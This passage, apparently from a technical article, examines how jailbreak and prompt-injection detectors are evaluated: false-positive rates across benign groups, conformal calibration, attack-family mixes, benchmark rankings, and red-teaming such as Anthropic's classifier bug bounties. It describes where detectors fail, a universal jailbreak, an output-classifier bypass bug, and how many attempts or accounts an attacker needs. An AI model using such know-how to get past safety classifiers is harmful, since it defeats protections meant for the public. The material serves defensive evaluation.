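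Detectors for prompt injection have the same problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts, then applied the same threshold to three other benign sets. Two of the detectors are versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, and one is a general language model (Qwen2.5-7B) used to check whether a text contains an injection.

| Detector | Calibration prompts | Benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset | Emails and tables | Prompts with words typical of attacks |
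|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

ProtectAI-v2 has the fewest false positives on one new set and the most on the other two. Sampling error with 399 calibration prompts might turn a 1% rate into 2% or 3%, but not into 40%. The three dedicated detectors also had very low thresholds, between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all the calibration prompts scored close to zero, so a slightly higher score was enough to flag an unfamiliar kind of text.

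### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Some test sets consist entirely of borderline cases, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026), Punjabi tested five classifiers on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from two such sets, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. The classifiers were Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, and at their default thresholds they flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

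These rates show that we can infer little about false positives on borderline requests from a default threshold. They don't estimate how many ordinary requests the classifiers would flag, because most users rarely send prompts like the ones tested.

Punjabi then gave each prompt its own threshold, based on the scores of paraphrases. This lowered the false-positive rate to 11–23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and 10–14% for the other four classifiers. Flagging prompts at random would give equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so at these thresholds those four had little or no ability to tell harmful requests from borderline prompts.

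Part of the loss comes from the method, because a prompt's rank among a few paraphrases can take only a few values, which limits how strict the threshold can be. With nine paraphrases, for example, the prompt scores highest of the ten about one time in ten by chance, so the lowest usable false-positive budget is 10%. Punjabi describes the four low detection rates as close to this kind of floor.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that the threshold of a guardrail for AI agents that answer email did not transfer to new kinds of legitimate work. The guardrail, DonkeyRail, compares the wording of an agent's reply with the records the agent has read, to catch replies that pass on a malicious instruction. It isn't a jailbreak classifier, but few studies test a threshold on new kinds of legitimate work.

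Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 legitimate replies for calibration. Xiao's rule for setting the threshold allowed at most three false alarms per model but produced none, because the highest scores were tied. Each model then wrote 192 more legitimate replies, from new request templates and with records in new formats. The guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). In an earlier run where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies. Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together, so the study can't separate their effects.

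The guardrail also lost most of its value at the stricter, calibrated threshold, where it caught 1 of the 19 Luna replies that actually passed on a working instruction, compared with 11 at the default threshold.

At the default threshold, the overall FPR also depends on the mix of tasks. Half of the legitimate tasks required the agent to quote a record or reuse a template, and the guardrail flagged 68 of Luna's 96 replies to these tasks and all 96 of Sol's. The other half were ordinary acknowledgements and paraphrases, and it flagged only 2 of each model's 96 replies. The FPR would therefore be about 2% in an office whose staff never quote old emails, but the guardrail might be unusable in an office that relies on templates.

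### Separate error rates for separate populations

Google DeepMind's researchers avoid a single FPR altogether. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. The researchers report the FPR separately for four benign populations:

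- ordinary short prompts, including chat and coding traffic;
- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a past data breach worked;
- longer conversations about security that never become malicious;
- coding requests with whole code repositories attached, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

The table gives these rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The last column is the share of attacks in very long prompts that each one missed.

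| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Security questions | Security conversations | Very long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The attention and MultiMax probes look equal on ordinary prompts. On very long prompts, MultiMax flags nearly 8% of harmless requests. The attention probe flags none, but this is not an advantage because it also misses 88% of the attacks.

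The MultiMax probe uses the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, so a longer prompt has more chances to produce a false alarm. A larger version flagged 1.1% of ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones. The researchers had trained the probes and set their thresholds without long prompts, partly because training on them cost 22 times as much.

They also chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, rather than fixing a false-positive budget. The FPR on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, each rate of missed attacks 5, and the FPR on benign security questions 2. They wanted almost no false flags on ordinary traffic but accepted occasional ones on security questions. Another company could choose different weights, but because these are published, readers can see how much each kind of error counted.

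### Who bears the false flags

The overall FPR is an average over groups of benign traffic, weighted by their size:

overall FPR = Σ w_g × FPR_g

where w_g is the share of benign traffic that comes from group g. A small group can have a very high rate without changing the average much. Take the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, with an FPR of 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 6.7% on security questions. If security questions made up 1% of benign traffic, the overall FPR would be 0.76%. The people who ask them, including students and those who defend computer systems, would face nearly ten times the rate of everyone else, and would meet it day after day.

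Groups can also differ by dialect or language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews earlier research in which toxicity models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, warns that safety classifiers flag too much in non-English languages such as German.

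Sabadin and colleagues also tested three multilingual safety classifiers on statements in eleven languages. Some statements were hateful but contained no slurs or insults, and others were harmless but resembled hate, for instance because they quoted an insult to object to it. Each cell gives the share of harmless statements flagged, then the share of hateful ones missed.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
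|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% / 15.0% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Arabic | 43.4% / 49.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.7% / 72.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

All three classifiers had their lowest FPR in Hindi, where they also missed the most hate. They could barely tell hateful Hindi statements from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.54, so a new threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other. An evaluator who checks for unequal treatment therefore needs both error rates for each group, because false positives alone would make Hindi speakers seem the best treated. The developers built these classifiers to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so their error rates on jailbreaks may be quite different.

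Small test sets can exaggerate differences between groups. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 prompts per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst. With 400 prompts per language, the gap would be 4.6 points. They recommend comparing the observed gap with the gap expected by chance. At a 1% FPR, 100 prompts per language would yield about one false flag in each, far too few to compare languages.

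A gap may also come from the test items. *SITO* (2026) measured a commercial text-safety service's FPR at 4.3% on text written in Ukrainian and 1.3% on English, with overlapping intervals. All the Ukrainian false positives were harmless items that differed from harmful ones by a small edit. The FPR was 0.8% on Ukrainian translations of the English items, so the language itself probably did not cause the gap.

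Separate thresholds for each group would even out the false-positive rates, but the operator would need to know which group a prompt belongs to. Software can usually identify a prompt's language, but it can't verify that someone asking about malware works in security. Attackers would also have a reason to claim to be in the group with the loosest threshold.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

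Conformal methods are a family of statistical procedures that set thresholds with a guarantee, whatever the distribution of the scores. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply one to phishing filters. For a new item x and n benign calibration items, the procedure computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With 999 calibration prompts and a 1% budget, it flags a prompt when at most nine of them score as high or higher. With a 0.1% budget the prompt has to outscore all 999, and with fewer than 999 the procedure can't flag anything.

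The procedure is guaranteed to flag a new benign item with probability at most α if the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition. The guarantee holds because the new item is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Ties only make the procedure stricter.

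Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration set and one new prompt. The threshold from one particular calibration set can therefore still have an FPR above α. In a robotics study, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a standard conformal method met its FPR target in only 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar tasks, where exchangeability fails.

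In Xiao's test of an email guardrail, the calibrated threshold flagged only replies that scored higher than all 192 calibration replies. Under exchangeability, it would flag at most 1 in 193 new replies on average, or about 0.5%, but Xiao measured rates of 7.8% and 35.9%. Conformal p-values without ties are evenly spread when exchangeability holds. In the audit of five jailbreak classifiers, Punjabi's p-values, based on ranks among paraphrases, were far from even, which suggests that exchangeability failed there too.

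There is a weaker guarantee for benign traffic that has changed. If ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign populations, meaning the largest difference between the shares of the two that fall in any one set of prompts, then

FPR ≤ α + ε

because the flagged prompts are one such set. The bound is too loose to be much use at strict budgets. When a new population raises classifier A's benign scores by 0.5, the distance between the two score distributions is about 0.20, so a 1% budget guarantees only an FPR below 21%, although the actual rate is 3.4%. An operator also needs a sample of the new traffic to estimate ε, and could simply use that sample to set a new threshold.

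Bista and colleagues tested the method on three models that scored emails for phishing. With Claude Sonnet 4, which gave only 11 distinct scores, a threshold chosen in the usual way for a 1% FPR limit had an FPR of 4.0% on the test emails. The conformal threshold had an FPR of 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers considered too low to deploy. The method picks a stricter threshold from those the scores allow, but doesn't improve the models' ranking of the emails.

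The guarantee doesn't cover recall or equal treatment of groups. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of AI agents' tool calls, sets separate limits for different parts of each call, which requires exchangeability within each part. Doing the same for languages would require a separate calibration set for each one, with at least 999 benign prompts for a false-positive limit of 0.1%.

Conformal calibration also gives no certified warning when exchangeability breaks, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes. Since almost all traffic is benign, an operator may still notice a sudden rise in the overall flag rate, but a high rate in a small group would barely change the overall rate.

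Even a calibration set from the operator's own traffic can be unrepresentative. Bista and colleagues point out that emails confirmed as legitimate are mostly those that a filter cleared, an analyst reviewed or a customer vouched for. If an operator calibrates a jailbreak classifier only on prompts that an earlier classifier passed, the set will lack the harmless prompts most likely to cause false alarms. The threshold will be too low for real traffic, no matter how many prompts the operator collects.

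## Tests that change the attacks

A true-positive rate (TPR) depends on the attacks in the test, just as a false-positive rate depends on the benign prompts. Changing the attacks does not change the threshold, but it can move the TPR anywhere between the rates for the easiest and hardest attack families.

### How the mix of attacks sets the average

If a share w_f of the attacks comes from family f, then

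overall TPR = Σ w_f × TPR_f

Suppose that at 1% FPR a classifier catches 99% of one family of attacks and 10% of another. If 90% of the test attacks come from the first family, its TPR is 90.1% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10%). If the test has equal numbers from each, its TPR is 54.5%. A second classifier that catches 80% of both families has a TPR of 80% on either test, so it ranks below the first classifier on the first test and above it on the second. The two tie when the first family supplies about 79% of the attacks.

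In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear probe on a Llama model's internal activations and compared it with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, at the same FPR of 3.0%.

| Type of attack | Llama Guard | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Instructions hidden in data | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 54.1% |

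At this FPR, the probe is clearly better at detecting jailbreaks, but an overall TPR could easily suggest the opposite. On a test that contained only plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, Llama Guard would have the higher TPR if plain requests made up more than about 44% of the items. With an even mix, Llama Guard's TPR would be 63% and the probe's 60%. With one plain request for every four jailbreaks, Llama Guard's would be 43% and the probe's 57%. The choice of FPR also matters. At 0.4% FPR, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5%.

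The rates in the table are averages over several datasets. At its default threshold, the probe caught 90.8% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

### Large gaps between families

Tehabsim and colleagues published a TPR for each of their twelve attack families. The table gives MTK's TPR on some of these families, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on real users' prompts.

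| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

MTK's mean TPRs on Llama-2 and Mistral are only 4 points apart, but on Llama-2 it catches nearly all the AutoDAN prompts and few of the SAA ones, while on Mistral it does the reverse. Pooling all the Llama-2 prompts would lower the TPR from 57% to about 51%.

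SAA on Llama-2 is the family whose TPR jumped to 100% when the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Its AUROC of 0.942 means that the FPR needed to catch one of these attacks averaged 5.8%, just above the realised 5.4%. Most SAA prompts scored in a narrow band under the threshold that gave the 5.4% FPR. At the 1% FPR budget, MTK caught none of them.

Loosening the threshold slightly would not fix every low TPR. On Llama-3, the linear probe caught no SAA prompts at the 5% FPR budget, and its AUROC for the family was only 0.586. This means that catching a given SAA prompt would require, on average, an FPR of about 41%. No practical threshold would help, so the detector needs a score that better separates these prompts from benign ones.

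In 11 of the 16 combinations of a model-internal detector and a chat model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20% at a 5% false-positive rate on at least one family with 50 or more prompts.

The number of prompts in a family can overstate how much evidence they provide. Because the SAA prompts all share one request, Tehabsim and colleagues built another 850 with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the SAA suffix, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests, so the attack text, not the choice of request, explains the misses on these two models. The researchers reused suffixes from the original prompts without adapting them to the new requests, so some of the new prompts may not work as jailbreaks.

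### Changing a detector's reference examples

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether the choice of MTK's reference prompts causes the gaps between families. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but were not in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts instead. They reset the threshold to the 5% budget each time and averaged the results over three sets of references.

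| Chat model | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like references | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the new references raised the TPR for SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven families by about 6 points. The mean over all twelve rose only from 72% to 75%, so an evaluator who reported only the mean would have missed most of the change.

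On Mistral the same change made MTK much worse. New references change the pattern of similarity for benign prompts as well as attacks, so adding examples of an attack doesn't guarantee that its scores will rise relative to the threshold.

Chance differences in the reference set can matter just as much. When the researchers randomly redrew MTK's references on Mistral and kept the same test prompts, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3% over 50 seeds. The 100% in the table of families comes from the random seed in MTK's public release. A single published TPR for a detector of this kind may therefore reflect a lucky or unlucky set of references.

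### Attacks that change over time

The mix of attacks also changes as new jailbreaks spread and old ones stop working. Piet and colleagues built their dataset, released in April 2025, to measure how these changes affect detectors. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023.

They had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they simulated usage. They took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten a day, favoring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals. This produced 3,000 of the jailbreaks. The other 900 came from a collection of forum posts and shared prompts, which they relabeled because many of the original labels were unsuitable. When a template had no harmful request, they added a different one each time.

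A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week, with its own verdicts as labels for the new prompts, reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3% at 0.1% FPR. Retraining on correct labels did no better. The benefit of retraining was smaller at 1% FPR, where misses fell from 2.0% to 0.2%.

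Retraining worked less well when the first detector was weaker. With only one week of labeled data to start from, the self-trained detector could not reach an FPR of 0.1%. At 1% FPR, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 96.3% when retrained every two months, compared with 98.0% for the detector that was never retrained. Training on its own labeling mistakes had made the self-trained detector slightly worse.

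The method also depends on attacks changing gradually. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on prompts from two automated attacks that were not in the dataset, and it caught 9% of one group and 12% of the other. If such attacks made up a tenth of the total, a detector that caught 99.8% of the rest would have an overall TPR of about 91%. Self-training could make this worse, because the detector would label the attacks it missed as benign and then train on those labels. The researchers' other detector, which tries a suspicious prompt with ten test requests, caught 40% of the first group and 59% of the second.

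The measured rate of decline is specific to this dataset. Each of the 76 templates accounts for about 1% of the jailbreaks on average, so missing one popular template could noticeably lower the TPR. The dataset covers only general-purpose, single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector, and adaptation could make its performance decline much faster.

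The mix of attacks has also changed in more recent data. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected prompt injections from live webpages between September 2025 and September 2026. One type, which tries to give the AI a new role, grew from 21.4% of distinct attacks in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. A change like this can lower a detector's overall TPR even if its TPR for each type stays the same. If a detector caught 50% of new-role attacks and 90% of the others, its overall TPR would fall from 81% to 76%.

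New attacks also appeared. The researchers classified each injection by its type, its goal and its place on the page, and the number of combinations they had seen rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614. They used an existing classifier and a list of text patterns to find candidate pages, so the count leaves out attacks that both missed, and the real variety is probably greater.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026. Between April and June, monitoring found three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that got past it, and the developers updated the model six times to cover them. They chose these six threats because current guardrails handle them badly, so the count doesn't show what share of all attacks the guardrail missed.

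### Attacks missing from the training data

Attacks in a test may differ from those in a detector's training data for reasons other than the passage of time. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 plain harmful prompts and 300 jailbreak prompts of three types absent from its training data. The model detected 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three types of jailbreak.

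Public benchmarks can hide this weakness if a detector was trained on them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the classifier Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 33.8% on 145 new ones. A version of Granite Guardian scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. That makes it more likely that Qwen3Guard's training had suited it to the public prompts in particular, although the new ones may have been harder.

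Fomin measured the effect of familiar data more systematically. The study combined 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

The probe can partly succeed in the easier test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so for these the dataset alone determines the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time from the Llama model's internal features.

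Some of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling the datasets' scores. Each dataset's scores came from a different probe, and pooling them would lower the AUROC if the probes' scores weren't comparable. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, also fell, by 1 to 25 points in the six cases where Fomin could compare the two tests.

Detectors do sometimes recognize attack families that were missing from their training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studied attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers left out one of four attack families at a time during training, and their detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family, with no false positives. All four families had the same goal, which may have made the missing one easier to recognize than a new family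 of jailbreaks that ask for many different things. Each test used about 1,000 benign prompts, so finding no false positives is also consistent with an FPR of 0.3%.

### Rankings that change between benchmarks

If detectors do best on attacks like those in their training data, the choice of benchmark can decide which detector scores highest. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested this for prompt injection by comparing fifteen detectors at 1% FPR on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains malicious instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench use the records that an AI agent's tools return, from everyday office, travel and banking tasks in AgentDojo and from customer service in τ-bench.

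| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of detector pairs in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so about half of the pairs were in the same order, as would be expected from two random rankings. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, neither 0.28 nor 0.31 is clearly different from zero, but a modest real agreement is also possible.

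The benchmarks differ in their benign items as well as their attacks, and Liu set a new threshold for each one, which explains much of PIGuard's collapse. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught almost three-quarters of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the benign records in that test. So many benign records scored high that the threshold for 1% FPR had to be above the scores of nearly all the attacks.

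Liu also ran a second AgentDojo test with the same kind of benign records but different wording for the attacks. The six best detectors ranked in the same order, and PIGuard's TPR rose only to 7.9%. Changing the wording therefore mattered much less than changing the setting, although two of the five new attack versions were variants of one in the first test.

### What the training data explains

Liu was able to examine the training data of two detectors. PIGuard's included 1,116 complete BIPIA items. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's data. PIGuard's 95.1% score was measured only on the test half, so it did not simply memorize those attacks. But it was trained on attacks from the same source, in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the score is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

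PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. When the instructions appeared inside the customer-service records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Having trained on an instruction gave it no visible advantage when the surrounding text was new, but only nine instructions were missing from the training data, so the test could have missed a small one.

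Horizon-Labs had the best results on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the injection datasets used to train it for exact copies of attacks from any of the benchmarks and found none, though this search would miss paraphrased attacks. The training data did include instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which resemble the agent benchmarks in form. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence fits this conclusion but comes mainly from two detectors.

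The form of the input can affect the TPR even when the attack stays the same. *BrowseSafe++* trains a detector on three text versions of each webpage. Its figures imply a TPR of 97% on the original HTML and about 84% on the two simplified versions, with thresholds set for an FPR of about 1%. Every version contained the full attack.

Detection rates also vary with the attacker's goal, even within a single benchmark. Some BIPIA attacks try to make the AI do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other detector exceeded 20%. On a benchmark with fewer of these attacks, most of the detectors would have a higher TPR and PIGuard's lead would be smaller.

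### Reporting results by family

Publishing the TPR for each attack family lets readers calculate an average weighted by the mix of attacks they expect. Readers who don't know what mix to expect can look at the range. The lowest rate is especially useful because attackers can choose which family to use.

The lowest measured rate will usually be too low if the families are small. Suppose a classifier catches exactly half of every family in the long run, and a tester tries 20 prompts from each of twelve families. By chance alone, the worst family's measured TPR would average about 32%. With 500 prompts from each, it would average about 46%. Evaluators should therefore give the number of prompts in each family and an interval for its TPR.

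To test a classifier on unfamiliar attacks, an evaluator needs attacks from a family, dataset or time period that was left out of training. If the evaluator also keeps the benign prompts and the threshold the same, any change in the TPR must come from the attacks.

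## Red-teaming by people who adapt to the classifier

A TPR on a fixed set of attacks measures the share of prewritten attempts that the classifier catches in one pass. An adaptive attacker changes each attempt in response to what the classifier flags, searching for attacks it misses, and may need only one. Detectors usually catch a smaller share of attacks designed against them than their published detection rates, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

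Developers therefore also pay people to attack their systems, a practice called red-teaming. Software can't yet replace these people. On a selected subset of the defenses tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human red-teamers as a group succeeded every time.

### Many attempts at a 99% detection rate

If a classifier catches each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

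1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts this is 63%. The attacker has a 50% chance after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. Raising the TPR to 99.9% cuts the chance for 100 attempts to 9.5%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. When the miss rate falls tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand, but a script can make the extra attempts with little effort.

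Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier always gives the same prompt the same score, sending that prompt again achieves nothing. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a method that the classifier misses 10% of the time, and that the classifier catches every attempt by the other nine. The TPR over all attempts is still 99%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds within 100 attempts is only 10%.

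Attackers can improve their chances by learning from flagged attempts. Suppose the classifier misses a first attempt 0.1% of the time, and the attacker learns enough from each flag to raise the chance of a miss by another 0.1 percentage points. The attacker then has a more than 99% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, although a test made up of first attempts would give a TPR of 99.9%.

An attacker may also be able to reuse a successful method. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, getting fifty answers separately would take about 5,000 attempts. If the first success revealed a method that worked on every later question, it would take about 150 attempts. A method that works on nearly all questions in a domain is called a universal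 jailbreak, and once one person has found it, others can copy it.

Banning accounts that are repeatedly flagged can end an attacker's search early. If the operator closes an account at its tenth flag, an attacker facing the 99% classifier has a 9.6% chance of success per account, assuming attempts are independent. With ten accounts, the chance returns to 63%, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the operator can stop people from opening new ones. The rule would rarely ban ordinary users if false alarms were also independent. At an FPR of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts would have roughly a one in ten million chance of ten false flags. A toxicologist's false alarms would not be independent, so this figure would not apply to them.

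### The 2025 bug bounty

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report weaknesses (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The company invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one classifier on its input and another on its output. Their task was to find a single method for getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

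Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. An answer passed if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an average answer from a model without safeguards. The participants knew how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The researchers estimated the total from usage logs, which they matched to the hours that 69 participants reported, so it would be too high if those participants exaggerated.

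Nobody found a universal jailbreak. When answers needed only half as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a program with ten easier questions would have recorded more successes against the same classifiers.

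Sharma and colleagues also read the highest-scoring reports and concluded that many answers had earned points from the grader without being much use to someone planning harm. They thought the grading was weaker than the classifiers. They were judging their own system, but the problem with grading applies to any program that pays by automated score, since participants will try to raise their scores.

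One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text. A test that only runs stored text through a classifier can't find this kind of failure.

The main weakness of the result is that, at the threshold used, the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would withstand red-teaming at a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

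### A more usable version and a public test

Sharma and colleagues then trained cheaper classifiers that refused far less, this time for chemical weapons only. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest TPR on a set of jailbreaks, within three limits on false positives:

- at most a 0.5-point increase on WildChat conversations with several turns;
- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries;
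- at most a 5-point increase on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look harmful.

The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks unlike those used in training from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made sixteen attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get past its classifiers for seven days. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, in more than 300,000 exchanges. Four people succeeded on all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

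That is far more effort than sixteen attempts, because a single method had to work on all eight questions, but it is also only a week. Nobody would have predicted either fact from a 4.4% success rate on prepared prompts.

Anthropic pointed out that the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants had a grader that told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered flags and fix the weaknesses they had found. But real attackers also have some advantages, such as having more than seven days and no reason to report a success.

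### The 2026 comparison on stored attacks

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had live red-teamers test the successor to this system and the three systems that led to it. The oldest kept the separate input and output classifiers. The second used an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. The third used two exchange classifiers in sequence, one that uses little compute followed by a better one. The final system screens exchanges with a linear probe, then judges the suspicious ones by combining the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

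For the first two systems, they set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. For the cascade, they set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and set the first to pass the vast majority of stored attacks on to the second. The cascade refuses only what both classifiers flag, so it refuses at most 0.1% of WildChat. For the final system, they reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

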